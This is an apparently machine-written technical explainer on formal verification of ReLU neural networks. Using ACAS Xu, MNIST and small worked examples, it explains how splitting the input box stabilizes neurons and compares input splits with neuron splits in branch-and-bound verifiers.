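# How splitting the input stabilizes ReLU neurons and reduces neuron splits in neural network verification

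## Background: ReLU networks, undecided neurons and two ways to split a proof

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some region. Most of this work concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) often fails to find one in a single step, so it divides the problem and proves the parts. It can split the input region into smaller regions, or it can pick one neuron and treat separately the case where the ReLU passes its input through and the case where it outputs zero. In a smaller input region, many neurons can only be in one of these two cases, so the verifier does not need to split on them.

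### The verification question

Each neuron in a ReLU network takes the outputs $h$ of the previous layer and computes a weighted sum plus a constant, $z = w \cdot h + b$, called its pre-activation. It then applies the ReLU to $z$. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, call a ReLU active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. As long as no ReLU changes state, the network is a linear function of its input (linear here allows a constant term). The network is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space is divided into polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces, and each polyhedron has its own linear function.

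An input box is the set of inputs that lie between a lower and an upper limit in every dimension. The half-width $e_i$ is half the distance between the two limits of dimension i. The verifier has to decide whether the output meets a stated requirement for every input in the box. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) puts all such requirements in the same form. If the requirement is that a weighted combination of the outputs, $c \cdot y$, exceeds a number b, the paper adds a last layer with weights c and constant −b. The network then has a single output, which is positive exactly when the requirement holds. The verifier therefore has to determine whether the minimum output over the box is positive. An input with a negative output is a counterexample and disproves the requirement. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either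 proves or disproves the requirement.

The usual small test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system was originally based on a large table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table took up over 2 gigabytes even after a 180-fold reduction, too much for certified avionics, so they trained a network to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with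 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, which score the advisories. The lowest score marks the best advisory.

One of their properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The box allows a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a heading almost opposite to the aircraft's own, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks they tried.

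Image classifiers have many more inputs than the ACAS Xu networks. An MNIST image shows a handwritten digit in 28 by 28 grey pixels, so its classifier has 784 inputs. In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) tried to prove, for 100 images, that a perturbation of radius 0.05 cannot change the label given by a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs each. Each pixel can change by up to 0.05 in either direction, so the allowed inputs form a box. Halving each input range once cuts an ACAS Xu box into 32 pieces, but it cuts the MNIST box into $2^{784}$, or roughly $10^{236}$.

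ACAS Xu is still in use as part of the benchmark set of VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the competition's seventh edition. MathWorks' worked example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, available since release R2026a, goes through all the ACAS Xu properties.

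### Pre-activation bounds and the three states of a neuron

For every neuron, the verifier computes pre-activation bounds, two numbers l and u such that z lies between them for every input in the box. Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. To get l, the verifier uses the lower limit of each incoming value with a positive weight and the upper limit of each incoming value with a negative weight. For u, it does the reverse. It uses each layer's limits to compute those of the next layer.

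The bounds put each neuron in one of three states:

- If l is at least 0, the neuron is active over the whole box, and its output is simply z.
- If u is at most 0, the neuron is inactive over the whole box, and its output is 0.
- If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable: the bounds leave its state undecided.

Active and inactive neurons together are the stable ones. Some papers write "unfixed" or "ambiguous" for unstable.

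A two-neuron network that Bunel and colleagues use as a running example illustrates this. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range over [−2, 2]. Neuron a has pre-activation $x_1 + x_2$, neuron b has pre-activation $-x_1 - x_2$, and the output is y = −a − b, where a and b are the values after the ReLU. The task is to prove y > −5. Interval arithmetic gives both neurons the pre-activation bounds [−4, 4], so both are unstable. Each can output at most 4, so the resulting bound is y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove y > −5.

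The property is still true, because a + b equals $|x_1 + x_2|$ for any input. This never exceeds 4, so y never drops below −4. Interval arithmetic could not prove this because it allowed a and b to reach 4 together, which would require $x_1 + x_2$ to be 4 and −4 at once. Botoeva and colleagues explain that the method ignores dependencies between inputs, and that the resulting overestimate grows with each layer.

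Loose bounds also inflate the count of unstable neurons. Suppose the small network had another neuron in a second layer, with pre-activation 5 − a − b. Its true range is [1, 5], so it is always active. Interval arithmetic gives [−3, 5], and a verifier using those bounds would count the neuron as unstable. Tighter bounds can show that such an apparently unstable neuron is in fact stable. Neurons a and b are truly unstable because both change state inside the box, so they can be resolved only by using a smaller region or splitting on the neuron itself.

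### Why unstable neurons are the hard part

When no unstable neurons remain, verification needs only simple arithmetic. Every active ReLU copies its input and every inactive one outputs zero, so the network is a single linear function $c \cdot x + d$ on the box. This function reaches its minimum at the corner where every input with a positive slope is at its lower limit and every input with a negative slope is at its upper limit.

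With m unstable neurons there are up to $2^m$ activation patterns, or ways to set each neuron active or inactive. Each pattern that can occur has its own linear function on its own piece of the box, and in the worst case a verifier must check all of them. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete by translating the logic problem 3-SAT into ReLU networks. Each clause of three true-or-false variables is encoded with one ReLU as $1 - \max(0, 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$, which is 1 if any of the three is 1 and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

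But $2^m$ is an upper bound, and real searches usually stay far below it. Even in the two-neuron example, only two of the four patterns cover any area, because a and b cannot both be positive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others. They also ran Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, on eight simple properties of two ACAS Xu networks. It solved three of them in about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were the ones where it could avoid splitting into cases.

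### The linear relaxation

A verifier can avoid enumerating patterns by giving up some precision. It replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. The best upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The ReLU's output is also bounded below by 0 and by z. Together the three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains the simpler variant used by fast verifiers, which keeps a single lower line $\alpha z$, with α anywhere between 0 and 1. With one line above and one below, the verifier can carry a linear bound backwards from the output to the inputs, layer by layer. This suits graphics processors and can be a few orders of magnitude faster than using the triangle in a linear-programming solver.

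The relaxation is imprecise because of the gap between the upper line and the ReLU. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line is at $-ul/(u - l)$. For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. It touches the ReLU at z = −1 and z = 1, but at z = 0 it allows an output of 0.5 where the true output is 0. For l = −0.1 and u = 1, the widest gap is only about 0.09. So a neuron whose interval barely crosses zero adds little error, and for an interval of given length the error is largest when zero is in the middle. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, so it has no gap.

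In the two-neuron example, the relaxation is enough to prove y > −5 with both neurons still unstable. It gives $a \le (x_1 + x_2 + 4)/2$ and $b \le (-x_1 - x_2 + 4)/2$. The inputs cancel in the sum, so a + b ≤ 4 and y ≥ −4. The relaxation also gives the extra second-layer neuron its true bounds, [1, 5], which makes that neuron stable. A verifier can therefore leave some neurons unstable, as long as it shrinks the gaps until the bound on the output is above zero. In larger networks, the gaps of many neurons add up and pass through further layers, so the computed bound can be negative even though the true minimum is positive, and the verifier then has to split.

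### Branch and bound, and the two kinds of split

Verifiers organize the splitting with branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at the start holds only the original box. It takes one subproblem and uses the relaxation to compute a lower bound on the output there. If the bound is positive, the property holds on that piece and the verifier discards it. If not, the verifier tries to find an actual input with a negative output, because one such input refutes the property and ends the search. If it finds none, it splits the subproblem in two, adds both halves to the list and repeats. The property is proved once the list is empty. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers that look very different, including Reluplex, are versions of this loop with different ways of computing bounds and choosing splits.

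An input split cuts the box in two along one input dimension, usually at the midpoint. Both halves are boxes, so the verifier can rerun the same bound computation on each. The narrower input limits tighten the bounds and can make unstable neurons stable. Bunel and colleagues point out that an input split affects the bounds in every layer, while a neuron split may not improve the bounds in the layers before that neuron. An input split also never creates an empty subproblem, whereas a series of neuron splits can impose contradictory constraints that no input satisfies.

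A neuron split creates two subproblems by constraining one unstable neuron to z ≥ 0 in the first and z < 0 in the second. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it has no relaxation gap. Because the number of neurons is finite, splitting must end, at the latest when the verifier has split every unstable neuron and has no ReLU left to relax.

The added constraint is hard to use, however, because it generally leaves a region that is not a box. If we split on a in the two-neuron network, the half with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ is a triangle. Neuron b is inactive everywhere in that triangle, so one neuron split settles both neurons. A verifier that recomputes b's bounds from the original square still gets [−4, 4] and treats b as undecided. Wang and colleagues designed Beta-CROWN to fix this by giving each split neuron an adjustable multiplier that includes its constraint in the fast bound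 computation.

An input split does worse on this network. Cutting the square at $x_1 = 0$ leaves a and b unstable in both halves, because the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, where both neurons change state, runs through both halves. But this example has only as many neurons as inputs, while an ACAS Xu network has 60 times as many, so one input split there affects many neurons at once.

The search effort on ACAS Xu also varies a great deal with the property. For the intruder straight ahead, Katz and colleagues needed 52,080 neuron splits over 42 networks. Another property, about a distant and much slower intruder, lets both angles take any value. It required 1,522,384 splits over the 41 networks where the proof finished, and timed out on the other four. The second property's wider input box is an obvious possible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of box width because the two properties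 also place different requirements on the output.

Either kind of split replaces one subproblem with two. A neuron split always decides one neuron and may decide others as a consequence, whereas an input split may decide none but can tighten the bounds of every neuron in the network at once. Botoeva and colleagues report that input splits stabilize ReLUs effectively, but they also warn that the number of subproblems grows exponentially with the number of splits. How many neuron splits does an input split save, and when is that saving too small to justify the extra subproblem?

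## How cutting the box fixes neurons, layer by layer

When an input split makes unstable neurons stable, the verifier needs fewer neuron splits. In the first layer, a short calculation is enough to find exactly which neurons a given input split will stabilize. In later layers, the input split acts through the relaxations of earlier neurons, and the benefit depends on which bounds the verifier recomputes.

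### What halving one input does to a first-layer neuron

A first-layer neuron computes $z = a \cdot x + b$ directly from the inputs. Let $m_i$ be the midpoint of input i's range. Every point of the box then has the form $x_i = m_i + e_i t_i$, with each $t_i$ between −1 and 1, so

$$z = (a \cdot m + b) + \sum_i a_i e_i t_i$$

The bracket is the value of z at the centre of the box. Each $t_i$ can vary independently of the others, so the sum is lowest when every term equals $-|a_i|e_i$ and highest when every term equals $+|a_i|e_i$. This gives the pre-activation bounds:

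$$l = a \cdot m + b - \sum_i |a_i| e_i \qquad u = a \cdot m + b + \sum_i |a_i| e_i$$

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, prove this formula for any linear function over a box. Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025. For a first-layer neuron the bounds are exact, because z equals l at one corner of the box and u at the opposite corner. An unstable first-layer neuron is therefore active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others, so a better bounding method cannot make it stable.

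Now halve input i at its midpoint, and suppose first that $a_i$ is positive. In the upper half, the midpoint of input i moves up by $e_i/2$ and its half-width falls to $e_i/2$. The value of z at the centre rises by $a_i e_i/2$, and the sum of the $|a_i|e_i$ terms falls by the same amount. In l these two changes add up, so l rises by $a_i e_i$. In u they cancel. The lower half is the mirror image: u falls by $a_i e_i$ and l stays where it was. If $a_i$ is negative, the two halves swap roles. In every case, the parent's interval [l, u] becomes

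$$[\,l + |a_i|e_i,\; u\,] \;\text{ in one child and }\; [\,l,\; u - |a_i|e_i\,] \;\text{ in the other.}$$

Each child still contains one of the two extreme corners, so only one of its bounds improves. When $a_i$ is positive, the corner where $z = u$ lies in the upper half, so $u$ cannot improve there.

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, derive the same quantity using linear programming. They treat each bound as the solution of a linear program and read off its shadow prices, the rates at which the bound changes as a face of the box moves. For a first-layer neuron, the lower bound changes at rate $|a_i|$ as one of the two faces in dimension i moves, and does not change as the opposite face moves. A midpoint cut moves a face by $e_i$, so cutting on the side that affects the lower bound shifts it by $|a_i|e_i$.

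An unstable neuron becomes active in one child if $|a_i|e_i$ is at least |l|, and inactive in the other child if $|a_i|e_i$ is at least u. The cut fixes it in both children only if both conditions hold, and adding them gives $2|a_i|e_i \ge |l| + u$. But |l| + u is the length of the interval, which is twice the sum of all the $|a_j|e_j$. So every other term must be zero and |l| must equal u, which means that the neuron depends only on input i (among the inputs that vary in the box) and changes sign exactly at the cut.

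Geometrically, an unstable neuron changes state along the flat surface $a \cdot x + b = 0$, which passes through the box. A cut fixes the neuron in any child box that this surface misses. The surface can't miss both children unless it coincides with the cut.

A neuron split fixes that neuron in both children, whatever the weights are, but by itself it doesn't change any other bound. An input split can fix several first-layer neurons at once, but it usually fixes each one in only one child.

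A cut moves a neuron's bound much less when the network has many inputs. The neuron's interval has length $2\sum_j |a_j|e_j$, so if n inputs contribute equally, one cut moves one end of the interval by 1/(2n) of its length. With the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, that is a tenth of the interval, and the cut fixes any neuron whose zero point lies in the tenth it removes. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST classifier, it is about 0.06%, and almost no neuron has its zero point that close to the end. Cutting the same input again moves the bound only half as much, because $e_i$ has halved.

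### Four neurons and one cut

This example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both in [−1, 1], and four first-layer neurons. Every half-width is 1, so each neuron's bounds are its constant plus or minus the sum of its absolute weights. All four neurons are unstable over the whole box. The table shows what happens when a verifier cuts $x_1$ at 0.

| Neuron | Whole box | Half with $x_1 \ge 0$ | Half with $x_1 \le 0$ |
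|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5$ | [−1.5, 4.5] | [0.5, 4.5], active | [−1.5, 2.5] |
| $z_2 = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1.5$ | [−4.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, 1.5] | [−4.5, −0.5], inactive |
| $z_3 = x_1 - x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−2, 1] |
| $z_4 = -2x_1 + x_2 + 1.2$ | [−1.8, 4.2] | [−1.8, 2.2] | [0.2, 4.2], active |
| Unstable neurons | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of relaxation gaps | 4.51 | 2.59 | 1.60 |

$z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_4$ have weights of absolute value 2 on $x_1$, so in each half the cut moves one of their bounds by 2. In the right half, $z_1$'s lower bound rises from −1.5 to 0.5, which fixes $z_1$. In the left half, $z_2$'s upper bound drops from 1.5 to −0.5 and $z_4$'s lower bound rises from −1.8 to 0.2, which fixes both. $z_3$ has a weight of only 1 on $x_1$ and bounds 2 away from zero, so it stays unstable in both halves. Cutting $x_2$ instead would move bounds by only 1 and fix no neurons.

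If the verifier instead splits on $z_3$ and leaves the other bounds unchanged, both subproblems have three unstable neurons, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_4$, with the same intervals as before. The input split left three unstable neurons in one subproblem and two in the other.

The last row of the table sums the relaxation gaps, $-ul/(u - l)$, of the unstable neurons. A gap shrinks whenever either bound moves toward zero, so the input split helps even with neurons it doesn't fix. For example, it reduces the gap of $z_3$ from 1 to 0.67 in both halves. The number of fixed neurons therefore understates the effect of the split. Splitting on $z_3$ instead removes its gap of 1 but leaves the other three unchanged, for a total of 3.51 in both subproblems. The sum is a crude measure, because in a real network each gap counts in proportion to the weights that follow it.

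The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neuron split because it ignores the constraint that the split adds. In the subproblem where $z_3$ is inactive, $x_1$ cannot exceed $x_2$. On that triangle $z_2$ is at most −0.5 and $z_4$ is at least 0.2, so both are stable. A verifier that used the constraint fully would be left with three stable neurons and only $z_1$ undecided, which is better than the input split. Whether it can do so with little computation is a separate question. A plain bound-propagation pass cannot, because it bounds each neuron independently, as *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers in feedback systems, points out. Such a pass can use a narrower box without modification because it starts from the input limits.

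### How the effect reaches later layers

We add a second-layer neuron with pre-activation $v = h_4 - h_2$, where $h_2$ and $h_4$ are the ReLU outputs of neurons 2 and 4. Over the whole box, $h_4$ lies in [0, 4.2] and $h_2$ in [0, 1.5], so $v$ lies in [−1.5, 4.2]. Both ends are attainable, so the neuron is truly unstable.

In the half with $x_1 \le 0$, neuron 2 outputs 0 and neuron 4 copies its input, so v equals $z_4$. Its bounds are [0.2, 4.2], which makes it active. The cut therefore fixes v indirectly, through neurons 2 and 4. Only $z_1$ and $z_3$ of the five neurons are still unstable, and any third-layer neuron that takes its input from v now receives an exact linear function. In the other half, neurons 2 and 4 are still unstable, v keeps the bounds [−1.5, 2.2], and four of the five neurons remain unstable. A split on $z_3$ would leave four unstable neurons in each subproblem, because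 v does not depend on $z_3$.

The verifier gets this result only if it recomputes v's relaxation. Over the whole box, the upper line for neuron 2 is $h_2 \le (z_2 + 4.5)/4$, and neuron 4's output is at least 0. Together these give a linear lower bound on v in terms of the inputs:

$$v \ge -0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 - 0.75$$

Its minimum over the whole box is −1.5, the true value. A verifier can keep this line and evaluate it on the smaller box. The formula for first-layer neurons applies unchanged to the line's coefficients, so the minimum for $x_1 \le 0$ rises by 0.5 × 1, to −1.0, and v still looks unstable. It would look unstable with any other possible lower line for neuron 4 too, since the best of them reaches only −0.8. The remaining error comes from neuron 2's upper line, which allows an output of up to 1 on a region where the neuron's true output is always 0. Once the verifier rebuilds the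 relaxation with the new bounds, that line disappears and the lower bound rises to 0.2.

A cut tightens a deep neuron's bounds in two ways. The verifier can evaluate the old line on the smaller box, which takes very little compute. It can also rebuild the line, which takes more compute but removes the gaps of neurons that have become stable and narrows the gaps of the rest. The second effect appears in the fast bound formula that Bunel and colleagues use to rank possible splits. For each unstable neuron, the formula subtracts the gap $-ul/(u - l)$ multiplied by a weight that depends on the later layers, and it subtracts nothing for stable neurons. Removing a term in layer 2 therefore tightens the bounds in layer 3, which may fix neurons there and remove further terms in layer 4.

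The rule that a cut fixes a neuron in only one child applies only to the first layer. A deeper neuron can appear unstable just because its bounds are loose, and a cut can then fix it in every child. The neuron 5 − a − b, added to the two-neuron example earlier, is always active, but interval arithmetic on the full square gave it the bounds [−3, 5]. After a cut at $x_1 = 0$, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 5] in both halves. After a second cut at $x_2 = 0$, it gives [1, 5] in all four quarters, so the neuron is stable everywhere, although a and b still change state in two of the quarters. The cuts were needed here only because interval arithmetic is imprecise. The linear relaxation already gave [1, 5] without any cut.

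Rubies-Royo and colleagues show that cutting the box never loosens the output bounds under the triangle relaxation. The relaxed output sets of the two halves both lie inside that of the parent box, because each linear program minimizes or maximizes over a smaller region.

That guarantee does not hold for the faster relaxation, which uses a single lower line $\alpha z$. A common rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower and upper lines. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) warns that a cut can flip α and loosen the bounds of later neurons.

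Recomputing bounds on a smaller box can make a stable neuron look unstable. For example, let $p = 0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.1$, again with inputs in [−1, 1], and let a later neuron have pre-activation $w = \max(0, p) - p$, where the second p comes through a stable neuron. Over the whole box, p lies in [−1.0, 1.2], so the rule gives the lower line p. The two p's cancel, so w ≥ 0 and the neuron is active. For $x_1 \le 0$, the range of p shrinks to [−1.0, 0.9], the rule switches to the lower line 0, and the bound loosens to w ≥ −0.9. To avoid this, the paper stores the parent's bounds and replaces them only where the new ones are tighter, for interior neurons as well as the output. This is always valid because anything true of the whole box is true of each half.

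A neuron split can start the same cascade, but, as Bunel and colleagues point out, it may not tighten any bounds in earlier layers. Bound computations run from the input forward, so a constraint on a neuron enters the calculation only at that neuron's layer. In an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 ReLUs, a split in the sixth layer would leave the bounds of the first 250 neurons unchanged.

The constraint may well imply something about those earlier neurons. Suppose a verifier splits on v in the example and considers the case v < 0. Then $h_2$ must exceed $h_4$, so neuron 2 must be active. Since $z_4 = -z_2 - 0.3$, neuron 4 must be inactive. The second-layer constraint therefore fixes the state of both first-layer neurons, but a forward pass over the original box would still give them bounds of [−4.5, 1.5] and [−1.8, 4.2].

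### The evidence from rebuilding bounds

Bunel and colleagues tested how much rebuilding the relaxation improves the lower bound on the network's output. They repeatedly shrank a box centred on the point where the output is lowest and plotted the computed bound against the size of the box. In one version they kept the linear relaxation built for the original box and changed only the input limits, and in the other they recomputed all the pre-activation bounds and rebuilt the relaxation at every size. Rebuilding gave higher, and so better, lower bounds.

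The test used two networks. The shallow one has 6 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 19 units, and predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The deep one is an ACAS Xu network. Rebuilding helped the deep network more, as the cascade would predict, since earlier improvements can accumulate over more layers. The plots show only the output bound, not the number of stable neurons, so they support the explanation only indirectly. Centring the boxes on the minimum makes sense because the verifier has the smallest margin there.

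A second comparison suggests that better bounds can justify their extra computation in a complete search. Planet, a verifier by Ruediger Ehlers, splits on neurons and uses a single relaxation built at the start. Bunel and colleagues' reluBaB also splits on neurons and uses the same triangle relaxation, but it recomputes every intermediate bound with a linear-programming solver after each split. On 188 ACAS Xu properties with a two-hour limit, reluBaB did much better than Planet, even though it took 1.69 seconds per subproblem on average, more than a thousand times Planet's 0.0015 seconds.

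The two programs differ in other ways too. Bunel and colleagues note that Planet uses a slower linear-programming solver. Planet also cannot stop early when a counterexample turns up, whereas reluBaB samples random points to look for one. But Planet is written in C++ and reluBaB in Python, and Planet has a conflict analysis that reluBaB lacks. These differences seem too small to explain a thousandfold gap in time per subproblem, so most of the gap probably does come from rebuilding the bounds.

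In the same experiments, Bunel and colleagues also ran BaB, which cuts the box in half along its longest edge and rebuilds all the bounds in the same way as reluBaB. The two methods performed about equally on ACAS Xu, even though its networks have five inputs and 300 neurons, which would seem to favor input splits. One likely reason is that reluBaB always picks the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one, so its constraints can affect almost everything computed after them. Another is that its linear programs include the split constraint, so the split can tighten other neurons' bounds instead of being wasted as in the four-neuron example. On this evidence, recomputing the bounds mattered more than the kind of split. The preliminary version of the paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), had already concluded that branching on inputs "does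 not contribute much" by itself, although it made possible an effective way of choosing the split that takes little computation.

Neuron splits worked better on networks with strongly correlated neurons. Bunel and colleagues built 81 small verification problems in which the neurons within a layer have nearly parallel weights, and both input-splitting methods came last. Fixing one neuron in such a layer largely determines the others. Neurons 2 and 4 in the example above are an extreme case, because $z_2 = -z_4 - 0.3$. If $z_4$ is at least 0, neuron 2 is inactive. If $z_4$ is negative, $z_2$ lies between −0.3 and 1.5, so neuron 2 remains undecided, though only a small part of that range is negative.

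Rebuilding all the bounds for each subproblem takes too long as networks grow. On the larger of two MNIST networks, with 4,804 ReLUs, a single linear program takes more than 2 seconds. First-layer bounds can be computed exactly without one, but the roughly 1,670 ReLUs in later layers each need two, one for l and one for u. At that rate, one subproblem would take nearly two hours. The programs for early layers are smaller, so the actual time is lower, but it is still far above the 100-second limit that Bunel and colleagues set for the easy properties. Neither reluBaB nor Planet solved any of those properties, so Planet's faster subproblems did not help at this size.

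BaBSR, the method that did well on these networks, recomputes the intermediate bounds with fast but rather loose formulas and focuses on choosing the right neuron to split. On the correlated networks, a variant that solved linear programs for one layer and used the fast formulas for the others beat both BaBSR and reluBaB. Accordingly, while the 2017 version of the paper rebuilt the approximation for every subproblem, the 2020 version recommends recomputing none, some or all of the bounds depending on the network's size, number of inputs and weights.

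### What verifiers recompute today

Descriptions of branch and bound still include recomputing bounds in the standard loop. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), for instance, the verifier tightens bounds after each split to slow the growth of the search tree. In practice, whether a verifier recomputes bounds depends on the kind of split and the size of the network.

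According to Zhou and colleagues, verifiers usually handle an input split by running a bound-propagation method such as CROWN on each new box, which produces new linear bounds on the output. Graphics processors have made this fast for small networks. In Zhou and colleagues' ACAS Xu experiment, unmodified α,β-CROWN processed about 7.2 million subproblems in 281 seconds, or roughly 25,000 a second, whereas Bunel and colleagues needed 2.11 seconds for each box on a single processor core. Much of the difference comes from hardware and from replacing linear programs with looser bound propagation, but a present-day verifier can still recompute the bounds for a very large number of small boxes.

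After neuron splits on large networks, most verifiers recompute very few intermediate bounds. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) shows how much computation this avoids. To update all the intermediate bounds after splitting a first-layer neuron, a verifier would have to compute two new bounds for every neuron in every later hidden layer. For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, that is 500 bound computations, compared with one for the output. The paper's verifier, BaDNB, computes the intermediate bounds once, for the original problem, and reuses them for every subproblem. This makes its relaxations looser but lets it visit many more subproblems in the same time, which worked better in the paper's experiments.

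Wang and colleagues made a similar choice in Beta-CROWN, which computes the intermediate bounds once and afterwards updates only those of the neurons it splits. The adjustable multipliers that carry the split constraints can tighten the intermediate bounds as well as the output bound. But then every neuron needs its own set of multipliers, and the number of variables grows with the square of both depth and width. For a few small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues instead spent 80% of the time budget computing exact intermediate bounds before branching, and found this beneficial. Zhou and colleagues confirm that existing implementations use fixed intermediate bounds. As a consequence, they write, loose intermediate bounds weaken the relaxation and force the search to branch more deeply.

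This difference in practice gives input splits an advantage that the algebra alone does not. Recomputing all the bounds after a neuron split would often fix several other neurons, as the triangle in the four-neuron example shows. A verifier that keeps its old bounds still treats those neurons as unstable and has to split on them one by one, unless the output bound turns positive first. After an input split, the verifier recomputes the bounds as part of its normal routine.

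*Clip-and-Verify* tries to close this gap with the faster of the two updates described above. It keeps the linear bounds it computed for each neuron at the start and re-evaluates them whenever the input box shrinks. A neuron split can also shrink the box, because the split constraint may exclude part of it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds.

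This shortcut loses no precision for first-layer neurons, whose lines are exact because they don't depend on any relaxation. From the second layer on, it misses any tightening that requires rebuilding the lines. In the five-neuron example, re-evaluation would correctly find neuron 2 inactive and neuron 4 active for $x_1 \le 0$. But it would give v a lower bound of −1.0, so v would stay on the list of neurons to split until the verifier rebuilt its line.

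## How many neurons stay undecided as the box narrows

A neuron can remain unstable because it changes state inside the box, as $z_3$ did, or because its bounds are too loose to show that it doesn't, as happened with v. Narrowing the box makes both causes less common, but at different rates, and these rates determine how fast the number of unstable neurons falls.

### True and apparent instability

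A neuron's zero boundary is the set of inputs where its pre-activation is 0. This boundary runs through the box if the neuron is truly unstable, but not if it is only apparently unstable. An apparently unstable neuron's state is undecided only because the bounds are loose.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, point out that loose bounds can make a verifier label a stable neuron as unstable, but never the reverse. Valid bounds always enclose the neuron's true range, so the verifier's count of unstable neurons is an upper limit on the number that truly change state.

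With more computation, a verifier can prove that some seemingly unstable neurons are stable without any splitting. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, give an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Fast bounds put one second-layer neuron between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program over the same box raises the lower bound to 0.0, so the neuron is active and needs no split. It also narrows the other second-layer neuron's range from [−0.42, 0.16] to [−0.3, 0.09], but that neuron remains undecided. Their verifier, VeriStable, repeats this tightening as the search proceeds.

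Splitting the input box can stabilize an apparently unstable neuron in every piece, but a truly unstable neuron stays undecided in every piece that its zero boundary crosses.

Zhou and colleagues note that each neuron removed from the count halves the worst-case search, so removing ten shrinks it about a thousandfold.

### A first-layer count is a count of distances

Take a box with centre m and the same half-width e in every dimension. By the bound formula for first-layer neurons, l is below 0 and u is above 0 exactly when

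$$|a \cdot m + b| < e \sum_i |a_i|$$

Dividing by the sum gives each neuron a distance, $d = |a \cdot m + b| / \sum_i |a_i|$. This is the half-width at which a box growing from m first touches the neuron's zero boundary. The neuron is unstable on a box around m exactly when the box's half-width e is greater than d, so the number of unstable first-layer neurons is the number with d smaller than e.

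For small boxes, the number of unstable neurons is roughly proportional to e if the distances are spread fairly evenly near zero. It levels off for large boxes, because every neuron is unstable once e exceeds the largest distance.

The four neurons in the earlier example, where both inputs lie in [−1, 1], have distances of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.4 from the origin. The table compares the results when a verifier repeatedly cuts both inputs at their midpoints with the results of shrinking one box around the origin.

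| Half-width | Number of pieces | Unstable neurons per piece, on average | Unstable neurons in one box around the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 64 | 0.48 | 1 |

The average number of undecided neurons per piece roughly halves each time the width halves, because the centres of all boxes that touch a given zero boundary form a band around it whose thickness is proportional to e. The zero boundary of $z_3$ passes through the origin, so every box around the origin touches it and the count in the last column stops falling at 1.

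The number of unstable neurons also varies around the average. Of the 16 pieces with half-width 0.25, five have none, seven have one and four still have two.

If the half-widths differ, $e\sum|a_i|$ becomes $\sum|a_i|e_i$. Halving the interval of one of five equally weighted inputs lowers this sum by a tenth. Where the average number of undecided neurons is proportional to the sum, it also falls by about a tenth. To halve that number, the verifier has to halve the intervals of all five inputs.

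### Boundaries in deeper layers

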